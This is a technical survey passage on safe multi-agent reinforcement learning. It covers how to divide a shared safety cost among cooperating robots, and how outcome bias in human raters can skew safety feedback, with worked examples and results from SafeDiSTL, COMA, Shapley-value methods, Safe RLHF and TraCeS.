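Three warehouse robots are pushing a heavy crate towards a delivery point, with a pillar in the way. Two push straight ahead, while the third pushes sideways to steer the crate around the pillar. The two overpower the third, and the crate hits the pillar. The simulator returns one cost for the whole team. If the learning algorithm assigns that cost equally to all three robots, it discourages the sideways push as much as the forward ones, although more sideways pushing would have prevented the collision.

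*SafeDiSTL* uses nearly this example and argues that equal charges can leave the team stuck in front of the obstacle. Given enough episodes, the robots do learn the right behavior from equal charges, because the crate hits the obstacle less often when the third robot pushes sideways. But the other robots also vary their actions, which hides the effect of any one push. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) notes that such noise is worst in large teams. Meanwhile, each robot can reliably lower its charge by not pushing at all.

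Some shared costs are easier to divide. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* writes the total cost as a sum over pairs of agents, which suits collisions between robots and gives 45 terms for a team of ten. However, the method assumes that each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action, which is false when agents push a crate together. Kushwaha and colleagues say that breaking a global constraint into local ones with provable guarantees is hard.

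### What if one robot had acted differently?

In this example with invented figures, the crate overlaps the pillar by 6 cm if no robot pushes sideways, by 4 cm if one does, and not at all if two or more do. Robots A and B push forward and C pushes sideways, so the overlap is 4 cm. The table shows how several rules would divide the blame for it, with negative numbers for credit.

| Rule | A | B | C | Sum |
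|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 4 |
| Compare with pushing sideways | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Compare with pushing forward | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Compare with the robot's average action | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The second and third rows use difference rewards, an older method that replaces one agent's action with a default action and keeps the others' actions fixed. The agent's charge is the actual cost minus the cost after the replacement. This requires an extra simulation for each agent, and the results depend heavily on the default. If the default is to push forward, A and B are charged nothing for hitting the pillar.

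Foerster and colleagues avoid choosing a default by comparing the agent's action with the average over its own policy. They developed the method, called COMA, for rewards. With *Q* as a central critic's estimate of the team's future cost, the same comparison for costs is

*Q*(*s*, **a**) − Σ πᵢ(*a*′ᵢ | *o*ᵢ) *Q*(*s*, (**a**₋ᵢ, *a*′ᵢ)),

where *o*ᵢ is agent *i*'s observation, **a**₋ᵢ contains the other agents' actions and the sum runs over every action *a*′ᵢ that agent *i* could take. The fourth row assumes that each robot pushes forward half the time. C then receives credit for steering away. The subtracted average has no effect on the expected policy update, so it reduces noise without introducing bias, provided the critic is accurate.

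COMA needs no extra simulations, but its critic must predict the results of actions the team didn't take. With continuous actions, such as forces, the algorithm can't try every alternative, so Foerster and colleagues suggest sampling some. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) returns to using a default action for such tasks, but one that changes over time.

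Changing one action at a time can also assign no blame to anyone. Suppose all three robots push forward, and the simulator emits a cost of 1 for contact with the pillar and 0 otherwise. Two robots would have to push sideways to clear the pillar, so changing only one robot's action leaves the cost at 1, and each robot gets 0 blame. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, found the same problem in a task where at least *m* of four agents had to choose a certain action and none did. Changing one agent's action at a time assigned no blame when *m* = 2, but when *m* = 1 it assigned the whole loss to each agent, making the total blame four times the correct amount.

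The comparison must also include every harm the designer cares about. *VERA* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained 20 mobile agents to send computing jobs to satellites and drones. For each decision, it scored eight candidate actions while holding the other agents' requests fixed. Without this comparison, the success rate fell from 54.6% to 40.1%, and coverage violations rose from 2.3% to 62.2%.

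In a second task, where agents shared a limited resource, every version with the comparison exceeded the capacity on 100% of decisions, compared with 1.4% to 5.7% without it. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the score, which rewarded agents for demanding more and left out the harm to others. This is plausible but may be incomplete, because correcting for that harm did not meet their criterion for a fix. In a third task, which involved force and contact, as pushing a crate does, training with the comparison collapsed on all ten random seeds.

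### Shapley values

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, considers groups of agents as well as individuals. Let *v*(*G*) be the amount by which the cost would fall if the agents in group *G* switched to safer actions. With *n* agents, agent *i*'s charge is

φᵢ = Σ [|*G*|! (*n* − |*G*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*G* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*G*)],

where the sum runs over every group *G* that does not include *i*. This is the same as letting the agents switch one by one, recording how much each switch lowers the cost, and averaging over all possible orders. In the crate example, whichever of A and B switches first removes the whole cost of 4. Each goes first in half of the orders, so each pays 2. When all three robots push forward and two must change, each pays a third.

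The number of groups doubles with every added agent, from eight for three agents to about a million for 20. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, make this manageable by sampling groups at random. They estimate each group's contribution by giving a central critic default actions for the group's members, which again requires choosing a default. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that learning values for many groups makes training unstable, and proposes learning the shares directly from the properties that define them.

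In *Who is Responsible?*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) apply Shapley values to recorded car crashes. At each step of a crash, they let a group of cars take the safest available actions while the rest repeat what they did, then calculate the remaining risk if everyone drives safely from then on. This requires a complete model of the cars' movements. Even four cars on a road of eight cells, with three actions each, need 331,776 values per time step. To save time, Niu and colleagues first drop every agent that could not have lowered the risk by itself. In the crate example where two robots have to change together, this shortcut would drop everyone.

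Shapley values can also penalise an agent for behaving better. Suppose two robots can avoid a pillar completely if both swing wide. If only robot 1 swings wide, the cost is 6. If robot 1 brakes, the cost is 4 whatever robot 2 does. Robot 2 never swings wide, so braking is the better choice for robot 1.

| Robot 1's action | Team cost | Robot 1's Shapley charge | Robot 2's Shapley charge |
|---|---|---|---|
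| Swing wide | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Brake | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Braking lowers the team's cost but doubles robot 1's charge, because the formula also includes what would have happened if robot 2 had cooperated. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule can avoid this problem and also meet three other reasonable conditions: the charges add up to the total loss, agents who contribute equally are charged equally, and agents whose choices make no difference are charged nothing. Their paper is about accountability for lost reward, but the proof also matters for training, since a learner changes its behaviour in response to its charge. For training, it seems better to drop the requirement that charges add up to the total loss than to penalise an improvement.

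*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) adds that Shapley values may assign more blame to agents that contribute more to the task. A robot that does most of the pushing could therefore receive the most blame when the crate hits something.

### Charging agents by their influence

*SafeDiSTL* asks how much a small change in each action would have changed the violation. If the simulator's equations are differentiable, the algorithm can calculate this for every action in an episode without replaying it. The methods need different things from the simulator:

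| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | The shared cost |
| Difference rewards | A default action and one extra simulation per agent |
| COMA | A central critic that can judge untried actions |
| Shapley value | A value for every group, or for a sample of groups |
| Sensitivity | Derivatives through the simulator, or many repeated runs |

The method works as follows:

1. The team plays complete episodes, and the simulator records the violation at each step. Suppose it is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.
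2. The algorithm converts these into the peak-based costs described earlier, here 0.2, 0.3 and 0.
3. For each agent *i* and step *t*, it calculates the sensitivity *z*ᵢ,ₜ, the size of the derivative of the episode's violation with respect to that agent's action.
4. It divides each sensitivity by the sum over all agents at that step. Suppose this gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at the second step.
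5. It multiplies each weight by the step's cost and by the number of agents. The cost of 0.3 becomes charges of 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09, whose mean is still 0.3.
6. A critic learns to predict each agent's future charges. The policy update then weighs the team's reward against that agent's own charges, using a multiplier.
7. The multiplier rises or falls according to the team's undivided cost, so the division cannot hide a violation from it.

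The third step uses a smooth version of STL robustness, because the exact value depends only on the worst moment and would give most actions a derivative of zero. If *g*ⱼ(*s*ₜ) is the margin for condition *j* at step *t*, the smooth version is

−(1/β) log Σ exp(−β *g*ⱼ(*s*ₜ)),

summed over all conditions and steps. A larger β brings it closer to the exact minimum. The algorithm uses it only for the derivatives and still computes costs from the exact violation.

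Only steps with a new worst violation have a cost to divide, so sensitivities from before the violation don't affect the charges. A robot that set the crate on course for the pillar and then let go may therefore be charged little. The critic can trace a robot's later charges back to its earlier actions, but it can't trace another robot's charges back to them.

### Results on three tasks

The paper compared SafeDiSTL with unconstrained MAPPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO, using six seeds per task. In the transport task, three robots push a package around one to three obstacles. The older methods did badly on this task with one obstacle, as described earlier.

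| Obstacles | MAPPO reached the goal | SafeDiSTL reached the goal | MAPPO-Lagrangian safe success | SafeDiSTL safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7% | 42.2% | 7.0% | 35.6% |
| 2 | 38.6% | 23.8% | 4.5% | 16.2% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 13.1% | 2.2% | 3.5% |

With one obstacle, SafeDiSTL has five times the safe success rate of MAPPO-Lagrangian but reaches the goal much less often than MAPPO. With three obstacles, it fails in more than 96% of episodes. Its lead is then smaller than the variation between seeds, and it satisfies the constraint in 17.4% of episodes, compared with 21.2% for MAPPO-Lagrangian.

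In the navigation task, four agents pass through gaps in two barriers while staying close enough together to communicate. Safe success was 43.9% for SafeDiSTL, 32.8% for MAPPO-Lagrangian and 0.8% for MAPPO. The two constrained methods, SafeDiSTL and MAPPO-Lagrangian, satisfied the constraint about equally often, at 54.7% and 56.6% respectively. SafeDiSTL did better mainly because it reached the goal in 71.9% of episodes, compared with 53.0% for MAPPO-Lagrangian.

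The traffic task has six regions that send vehicles through a shared central region, which becomes congested above about 8,786 vehicles. SafeDiSTL completed 71.4% as many trips as MAPPO, compared with 47.6% for MACPO and 42.5% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. All three constrained methods nearly eliminated overloading.

### How much of the gain comes from attribution

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of attribution, because the methods also differed in other ways. The baselines used the violation at every step as their cost, while SafeDiSTL counted only new peaks in the violation. In the transport and navigation tasks, SafeDiSTL trained one policy network for all agents, while MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO trained a separate one for each. MAPPO-Lagrangian also reset its multipliers before each agent's update.

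The paper's ablation, a test that removes one part of a method, gives a fairer comparison. It keeps SafeDiSTL's cost and shared network but divides the cost equally. One version updates the multiplier in fixed steps, and another uses Adam, which adapts the step size.

| Measure | MAPPO-Lagrangian | Equal shares | Equal shares with Adam | SafeDiSTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, one obstacle: safe success | 7.0% | 0.2% | 5.6% | 35.6% |
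| Navigation: safe success | 32.8% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 43.9% |
| Traffic: trips relative to MAPPO | 42.5% | 78.6% | 100.2% | 71.4% |
| Traffic: time over the limit relative to MAPPO | 0.9% | 0.5% | 100% | 0.3% |

The transport results support attribution most strongly. With equal shares and fixed steps, teams kept the package clear of the obstacle in 74.4% of episodes but reached the goal in only 0.5%. This fits the prediction that equal shares leave the robots stuck.

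In navigation, equal shares did far worse than MAPPO-Lagrangian, which also gives every agent the same cost signal. Using a cost at every step raised safe success with equal shares to 12.0%, still well below MAPPO-Lagrangian. Something other than the division of blame must have hurt both equal-share versions, perhaps multiplier settings that suited SafeDiSTL better, so the gap between 2.6% and 43.9% probably overstates how much attribution contributes.

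In the traffic task, equal shares of blame with fixed-step multiplier updates completed more trips than SafeDiSTL, and both had almost no overloading. Attribution therefore cannot explain SafeDiSTL's lead over the older methods on this task. That lead must come from the new cost or the other differences in training. The choice of multiplier update mattered much more than attribution, since the version with Adam failed to enforce the limit at all.

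### Charging a robot that helped

The weights measure the size of an agent's influence but not its direction. The robot with weight 0.6 is still charged 0.54, more than the other two combined, even if it was steering the crate away from the pillar. The critic partly makes up for this, because the policy learns from the difference between the actual and predicted charges. If the robot's sideways push made the collision milder than predicted, its charge may also be lower than predicted, and training then reinforces the push.

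A robot can also lower its charge by giving up its influence, without making the team any safer. Suppose the robot with weight 0.6 lets go of the crate and the violation stays the same. The other two weights become 0.75 and 0.25, and the charges change from 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09 to 0, 0.675 and 0.225. The transport task discourages this by rewarding robots for approaching the package and pushing together, but another task might not. Designers should check whether agents' weights fall during training while the team's cost stays the same.

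*SafeDiSTL* acknowledges that its weights ignore direction, and that preserving the total cost does not make the policy updates unbiased. It adds that derivatives may be hard to obtain when robots make and break contact, which is why its transport simulator uses artificially smooth contact forces. An ordinary simulator can estimate the derivatives by changing each action slightly and rerunning the episode. For three robots with two force components each over 500 steps, this would take up to 3,000 such runs per episode.

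*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) holds agents responsible only for risk they could have avoided. Its method, for cars merging onto a motorway, predicts what may follow each available action and measures the action's risk as the average of the worst predicted costs. It then builds a safer version of the agent's policy by multiplying each action's probability by exp(−β × risk) and rescaling the results to sum to 1. The agent is responsible only for the amount by which its chosen action's risk exceeds the average risk under this safer policy.

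In the first crate example, if each robot pushes forward half the time and β is 0.5, A and B are each responsible for about 3.5 and C for nothing. These numbers add up to more than the cost of 4, but Teng and colleagues use them only to decide how strongly to correct each agent's policy. In dense simulated traffic, their system's success rate was 66% higher than the best baseline's, and its crash rate was 56% lower than the lowest baseline crash rate. The system also changes the rewards and checks each policy update for safety, so these results do not show how much the responsibility rule contributed.

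## Getting unbiased safety feedback when safety slows the task

A programmer can easily write a cost for contact between two robots, but it is much harder to write one for crowding a worker or for edging into a passage to make the other robot back off. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) gives the example of a car leaving its lane, which may be right at low speed to avoid a pothole and wrong at high speed on a clear road. No fixed cost for time outside the lane fits both cases. People can often judge such behaviour when they see it, and a learning algorithm can turn their judgements into a cost. But people also see whether the robots finished the job, and that can affect what they report about safety.

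### What unbiased feedback means

Safety feedback is unbiased if, at equal danger, the judgement does not depend on whether the task went well:

P("unsafe" | danger *x*, task succeeded) = P("unsafe" | danger *x*, task failed) for every *x*.

An unbiased rater can still make mistakes. If a rater misses one in five contacts in both successful and failed episodes, the count is a fifth too low, and the designer can allow for that. Missing two in five when the robots deliver and none when they don't is worse, because the safety signal is then biased towards teams that deliver.

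"Danger" can mean harm that occurred or risk the agents took. Under Race, where both warehouse robots head for the passage at once, a rater who looks for harm should flag only the one episode in ten with contact, while a rater who looks for risk should flag every episode. Judging risk gives the learner many more examples of danger, but it requires raters to imagine what could have happened.

### Judging a decision by its result

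Outcome bias is the habit of judging decisions by their results. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation for a man with chest pain. The operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students gave this choice an average rating of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had the same information in both versions.

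A later experiment used gambles, so that nobody could suspect hidden medical facts. A man chose between a guaranteed $200 and an 80% chance of $300, and 40 people rated his choice on a scale from −30 to 30.

| Choice | What happened | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | He won $300 | 7.5 |
| Gamble | He won nothing | −6.5 |
| Certain $200 | The gamble would have won | 9.3 |
| Certain $200 | The gamble would have lost | 15.1 |

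The last two rows suggest a problem for Yield. If a robot waits and nothing comes through the passage, the wait looks unnecessary in hindsight, even if it was the right choice given what the robot could observe.

Telling raters to ignore the result is probably not enough. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether results should count, and seven said no but still showed the bias. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Successful operations raised the ratings by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, and by 0.64 among people who said results should not count. The original effects were smaller, perhaps because each student saw both versions, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it.

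These experiments concern human decisions whose result was either the harm itself or a sum of money. They do not test whether a completed delivery makes a near miss between robots look safer, though that effect seems likely.

Baron and Hershey add that a result is legitimate evidence about a decision when the judge lacks facts that the decision maker had. A rater who cannot tell how fast two robots are moving may reasonably infer from a crash that they were going too fast. The designer can reduce the need for such guesses by displaying speeds and clearances, and can end the clip before the result appears.

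### Trainers who praise more than they criticise

Some systems let a person reward or punish the agent while it learns. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had 18 people teach a simulated robot to bake a cake by sending it positive and negative messages. On average, 69.8% of the messages were positive. Most participants favoured praise even in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was behaving correctly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage the robot, or gave up on criticism because it had no visible effect.

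*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) found the same tendency in data from 46 trainers. All but one gave more positive than negative reward, and the exception gave equal amounts. Eight of the trainers were teaching Tetris agents that could not clear even ten lines a game.

An agent that maximises praise may avoid finishing its task. With γ = 0.99, going round in a circle for an average reward of 0.5 per step is worth about 50, which may be more than the agent gets for reaching the goal and ending the episode. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. They tested reward models learned from 19 trainers on a task where a car must climb out of a valley, and without discounting, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance. A trainer who praises a warehouse robot for giving way could likewise teach it to keep approaching the passage and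 backing off.

If the feedback is used only as a cost, the robot gains nothing by repeating safe behaviour, because a cost is never negative. But this relies on trainers to criticise unsafe behaviour, which they seem reluctant to do. Asking them to label every clip "safe" or "unsafe" is better than waiting for them to object.

### What the judges get to see

Raters can judge only what the current policy does. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024), the cars' initial policy was so dangerous that raters would have had to label every long clip unsafe, which would have given the algorithm nothing to learn from. A well-trained team creates the opposite problem, since nearly every clip is safe. It may also reach situations no rater has judged, such as two robots passing each other at speed with 10 cm to spare.

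Chirra and colleagues therefore request labels only for runs that contain enough unfamiliar states. Their method took about 1,950 requests and worked better than choosing 2,000 runs at random or by the model's uncertainty. The number of requests also falls automatically as the policy stabilizes.

Raters' standards may also shift. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that much earlier research assumed feedback does not depend on the learner's current policy. Someone who has just watched fifty crashes might let pass a scrape they would have flagged a week later. Mixing old and new clips in random order would reveal such a shift.

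Teams are harder to rate because the rater has to watch several agents at once. In a team of ten, any of the 45 pairs could come too close while the rater is looking elsewhere. If raters tend to watch the robot that is about to deliver, they will miss more close approaches in successful episodes and rate those episodes as safer than they were. This is a conjecture, since Thomaz and colleagues and Knox and Stone studied people who trained one agent at a time. Until someone measures the effect, a cautious designer can show each rater only one pair of robots.

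### How a careful rater comes to prefer Race

Even a rater with none of these biases can give misleading feedback if a single answer has to cover both speed and safety. Suppose a rater compares one episode of Race with one of Yield and prefers the one without contact, or the faster one if both or neither have contact. Race is always faster and avoids contact in 90% of episodes, so it wins about 90% of the comparisons.

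Learning algorithms often convert such answers into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*u*_A − *u*_B))),

where *u*_A and *u*_B are the scores. Equal scores mean that the rater picks each option half the time. Training finds the scores that make the recorded answers most likely. For a preference of 90%, the difference is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, so Race scores 2.2 higher than Yield.

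This number does not depend on how serious a contact is. If each step of contact did 1,000 points' worth of damage, Race would be worth 60 − 500 = −440 and Yield 40 − 5 = 35. The rater would still give the same answers, because the rater reports only which episode was better. More comparisons would only make the estimate of 2.2 more precise.

Scoring episodes instead of policies does not fully solve the problem. Our rater always ranks a fast episode without contact above a slow one without contact, and both above one with contact. Race still has the higher average score unless the drop from "slow" to "contact" is at least about nine times the drop from "fast" to "slow". We can estimate the size of these drops only if raters are sometimes inconsistent. If 60% prefer fast to slow and 99.9% prefer slow to contact, the drops are about 0.4 and 6.9, and Yield scores higher. But these numbers measure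 how consistently people agree, which may have little to do with how much damage a contact causes.

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) studies raters who want different things from a task but share a safety rule. It proves that a model trained on unlimited comparisons ranks every safe run above every unsafe one if the raters' penalty for an unsafe step exceeds 2*L* times the largest task reward per step, where *L* is the number of steps. With 100 steps and task rewards of at most 1, the penalty must exceed 200. The proof guarantees this order but not the size of the gaps between scores, so a team trained on these scores could still choose Race.

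Lin and Brown also show that the model learns the task preferences of whoever supplies most of the data. In one test, the majority wanted a robot to stand still and supplied ten times as much data as the rest, and the model overrated standing still. Similarly, a crowd that mostly wants fast deliveries would push the scores towards speed. Their method learns a set of skills from the preferences and trains a policy to combine them on a new task, so nobody has to weigh two rewards against each other. In single-agent tasks and one small language task, it greatly reduced safety costs compared with training on the task reward alone.

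A simpler remedy for the warehouse is to have raters compare batches of episodes. A hundred episodes of Race contain about ten with contact, while a hundred of Yield usually contain none. A rater who prefers the batch with fewer contacts will almost always choose Yield.

### Separate ratings for safety and the task

The designer can also ask two separate questions. The first is "Did the robots touch?", and the share of episodes that get a yes can be used directly in a limit on the probability of contact. The second is about speed, and its answers supply the reward.

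*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to a language model. Raters first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. When a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

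The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. The harm rankings and safety labels together train a cost model *C*, which minimises

−log σ(*C*₁ − *C*₂) − log σ(*s*₁*C*₁) − log σ(*s*₂*C*₂),

where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), answer 1 is the more harmful of the pair, and *s* is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term gives more harmful answers a higher cost. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it. A constraint needs this fixed zero, because rankings alone only show which of two answers is worse, and both may be acceptable.

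Raters agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness (69.0%) and safety (66.5%) separately than when they gave a single overall preference (61.7%). A likely reason, given in *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback on generated text, is that people find it hard to reduce a complicated output to one score.

Dai and colleagues then trained the model with a multiplier on the cost. None of seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100 worked as well. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on their test questions had fallen from 53% to 2.5%, though adversarial questions researchers added between rounds also contributed.

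The agreement figures do not show that the safety ratings were unbiased, because raters who share a bias also agree with one another. Baron and Hershey's students also answered a separate question about the quality of the thinking, and the result still influenced them. It therefore seems wise to hide the task from safety raters as well as ask about safety separately. In the warehouse, they could watch clips that leave out the loads and the clock and end before either delivery. The evidence from *Safe RLHF* comes only from a language model that answered single questions, so it does not show whether separate ratings help as much with teams of robots.

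### Labels for segments and whole runs

Raters do not have to judge every step. In the method of Chirra and colleagues, a rater watches a whole run and then labels each segment of it, which may be one step or the entire run. A segment is unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. The algorithm gives every state the label of its segment and estimates

probability that a state is safe = appearances in safe segments / all appearances.

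The learned cost is 1 if this probability is below one half, and 0 otherwise. With accurate labels and enough data, the method can only overestimate the cost, because an unsafe state never appears in a safe segment. A policy that stays within budget on the learned cost therefore also stays within budget on the true one.

The learned cost can penalise harmless states, though. If the warehouse robots back out of the passage only after a crash, backing out appears only in unsafe runs, so the learned cost penalises it. Shorter segments reduce this error but require more labels.

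Biased raters can also remove the guarantee. Suppose they overlook contact in 60% of the episodes that end with both deliveries, but in only 10% of the others. If half the episodes with contact end with both deliveries, raters overlook 35% of contacts, and the learned cost of contact is 1. If the team improves until 90% of those episodes end with both deliveries, raters overlook 55%. Most of the new labels for contact are then "safe", so a model trained on them gives contact a cost of 0, even though the team is no safer than before.

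Chirra and colleagues did not test for this bias. Their labels came from a script that used the simulator's true cost, and they call for experiments with human raters. In seven of 11 tasks, the method trained on these accurate labels reached about 80% or more of the performance of the best run that was given the true cost. A four-legged robot trained on a cost learned from a much simpler robot was also about as safe as one trained on the true cost.

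One of the comparison methods mixed the two signals by accepting a run as good only if it was safe and earned a high reward. In a task where a robot must circle without crossing a boundary, this method violated the limit in 35% of steps, compared with 11% for a variant that kept the signals apart and 1.9% for Chirra and colleagues' method. Keeping the signals apart is evidently not enough by itself, since the variant that did so violated the limit in 59% of steps on a simulated runner. The mixed method never violated the limit on that task, but it earned hardly any reward.

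Low and colleagues ask for even less, a single "accept" or "reject" for a run or for the part of it up to some step. Their algorithm, TraCeS, gives each step a factor between 0 and 1 and multiplies the factors to predict whether the rater will accept the run. Here is a run of four steps with invented factors:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Predicted chance of acceptance so far | 100% | 90% | 45% | 45% |
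| Cost (−ln of the factor) | 0 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0 |

Step 3 gets most of the cost because it reduces the chance of acceptance the most. If the designer wants raters to accept at least 90% of runs, the budget is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. This budget is slightly stricter than necessary, and it works with any constrained learning algorithm.

In the eight tasks in Low and colleagues' main results, TraCeS kept the average cost below the limit of 25 without being given the cost or the limit. It usually earned somewhat less reward than a method that was given both. It needed roughly 2,700 to 5,800 labelled runs per task, which would take a human rater weeks to label. But in a small test where a person marked whether a simulated runner fell within 150 steps, 100 labelled runs were enough for TraCeS to do better than two alternatives.

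TraCeS assigns cost to steps more common in rejected runs than in accepted runs. If raters reject runs more readily when a delivery fails, it will also assign cost to steps typical of failed deliveries. Waiting outside the passage could be one of these steps, and the team would then learn that giving way is unsafe.

Chirra et al. and Low et al. both worked with single agents. A team could use either method to learn a shared cost, but it would still need to divide that cost among its members.

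### Learning constraints from demonstrations

Demonstrations can replace raters entirely. If a skilled driver takes a long route when a shorter one would earn more reward, an algorithm can infer that some constraint rules out the shorter one. This works only if the algorithm uses the driver's actual goal. If it models the driver as wanting to be fast when the driver was in no hurry, it will infer a nonexistent rule against speed. Chirra and colleagues add that demonstrations may be hard to obtain when the robot's body differs from a human's.

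Selecting for success can bias this method as well. If a designer keeps only the demonstrations that ended in a delivery, the data will include attempts where an agent raced and got lucky, but not cautious attempts that ran out of time. An algorithm trained on this data would learn that racing is allowed.

With several agents, a pause has more possible explanations. Robot B may be waiting because a rule forbids entering, or because it expects robot A to come through. An algorithm has to model both robots' choices to tell these apart. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) cites research on this problem, including a method that learns constraints from agents whose plans are locally best replies to one another, and a 2026 paper on inferring constraints from other agents' safety filters.

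### Rules in plain language

A designer can also write a rule such as "do not make a worker step aside" and have a language model check recordings or logs against it. This suits rules that people understand easily but cannot turn into a formula, and the model can check every episode. *Bridging the Gap* describes using language models to judge text against written principles, and reports that such feedback has made models less harmful without making them less helpful.

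Language models' ratings of text roughly match human ratings. Dai and colleagues compared their final model with the original using Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Harmlessness rose by 238 points in human ratings and 268 in ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4. Helpfulness rose by 364 points in human ratings and 245 in GPT-4's.

But different model judges can rank the same methods in opposite orders. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared its method with Safe RLHF on several language models. On Mistral-7B, a cost model trained on human labels rated the paper's method more harmless than Safe RLHF, at 2.5 against 1.7, while GPT-4o rated it less harmless, at 7.4 against 8.5.

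These comparisons involve text, so they do not show how well a model would judge a log of ten moving robots. A model that agrees with people could also share their biases. A log that ends with "both deliveries complete" could influence a model as well as a person, so the designer should remove such lines before asking about safety.

### A check with a hidden cost

A designer can measure the bias directly in a task where the simulator does have a true cost:

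1. Record episodes from several policies, including poor ones, so that contact occurs in both successful and failed episodes.
2. Hide the cost and the reward from the judges, whether they are people or models.
3. Ask them to label each episode safe or unsafe.
4. Compare their errors in successful and failed episodes, separately for episodes with and without contact.

The results might look like this, with invented figures for 100 episodes of each kind:

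| Episode | Labelled unsafe | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Contact, task succeeded | 62 | 38% missed |
| Contact, task failed | 88 | 12% missed |
| No contact, task succeeded | 4 | 4% false alarms |
| No contact, task failed | 15 | 15% false alarms |

The judges are right in 83% of cases, but their errors make success look safer relative to failure. They miss three times as many contacts when the task succeeds as when it fails, and raise nearly four times as many false alarms when it fails.

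Some of the gap could have another cause, such as contacts in failed episodes being harder and therefore easier to notice. The designer can rule this out by copying Baron and Hershey's method. The simulator replays the same crossing with two endings, one where the robots deliver and one where a motor fails after the crossing. Any difference in the safety labels beyond chance must then come from the ending. Each judge should see only one version, since people who see both may remember their first answer.

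Chirra et al. and Low et al. also hid the true cost from the learner, but they used it to generate most of their labels. Unlike this check, which tests whether the labels are good, their experiments test whether an algorithm can learn from good ones.

If the bias is stable, the designer can correct the totals. With the error rates above, the true share of successful episodes with contact is

(share labelled unsafe − 0.04) / (0.62 − 0.04).

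If judges label 10% of successful episodes unsafe, the corrected estimate is 10.3%. The correction adjusts the measured rate for a policy but not the labels of individual episodes, so it is more useful for adjusting a multiplier than for training a cost model. It becomes unreliable when contact is much rarer than false alarms.

The check assumes that people judge harms that have no formula, such as crowding a worker, the same way they judge contact. They may well be more biased about crowding, because the evidence is vaguer and so the result can influence them more.

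### Whether a neutral rating exists

Some trade-offs between safety and the task are matters of value. A robot carrying a defibrillator may be allowed to pass a worker with 30 cm to spare, even if that would be unacceptable for a robot carrying boxes. On this view, a safety rating that ignores the task is biased, because it reflects the values of someone who cares little about it. Chirra and colleagues themselves say that judgements of safe driving vary with individual preferences.

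To give unbiased feedback, raters have to ignore how the task turned out, but they can know its purpose. They may know that the robot is carrying a defibrillator, since that was true before it passed the worker. Whether the patient survived has no bearing on how close the robot came. Raters can also estimate the danger and let whoever sets the risk budget decide whether it was worth it. The defibrillator robot then gets a larger budget, but the raters' estimate of the danger of passing 30 cm from the worker stays the same.

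This reply works well for contact and distance but less well when people disagree about what counts as harm. Someone has to decide whether making a worker step aside is a harm, just as Dai and colleagues had to choose their 14 categories. Even with those categories and separate questions, their raters disagreed about safety a third of the time. Averaging such answers hides the disagreement. Reporting them by group, such as warehouse workers and managers, at least shows the designer whose standard the cost function follows.

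Liang and colleagues let users choose how to balance harmlessness and helpfulness. They train one language model to be harmless and another to be harmful, subtract the second model's weights from the first's, and add a multiple of the difference to a base model. They do the same for helpfulness, and users can change either multiple in seconds without retraining. This suits a writing assistant, where the person who chooses the setting also reads the answer. When two robots share a passage, an operator who makes one less cautious also puts the other robot and any nearby workers at risk, so those affected should have a say in the setting too.

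## Testing whether the trained team is safe

The tester freezes the trained team's policies, runs new episodes, records whether each one was safe and whether the task succeeded, and counts the results. People who rate safety, though, do better without knowing whether the task succeeded.

### Return and cost together

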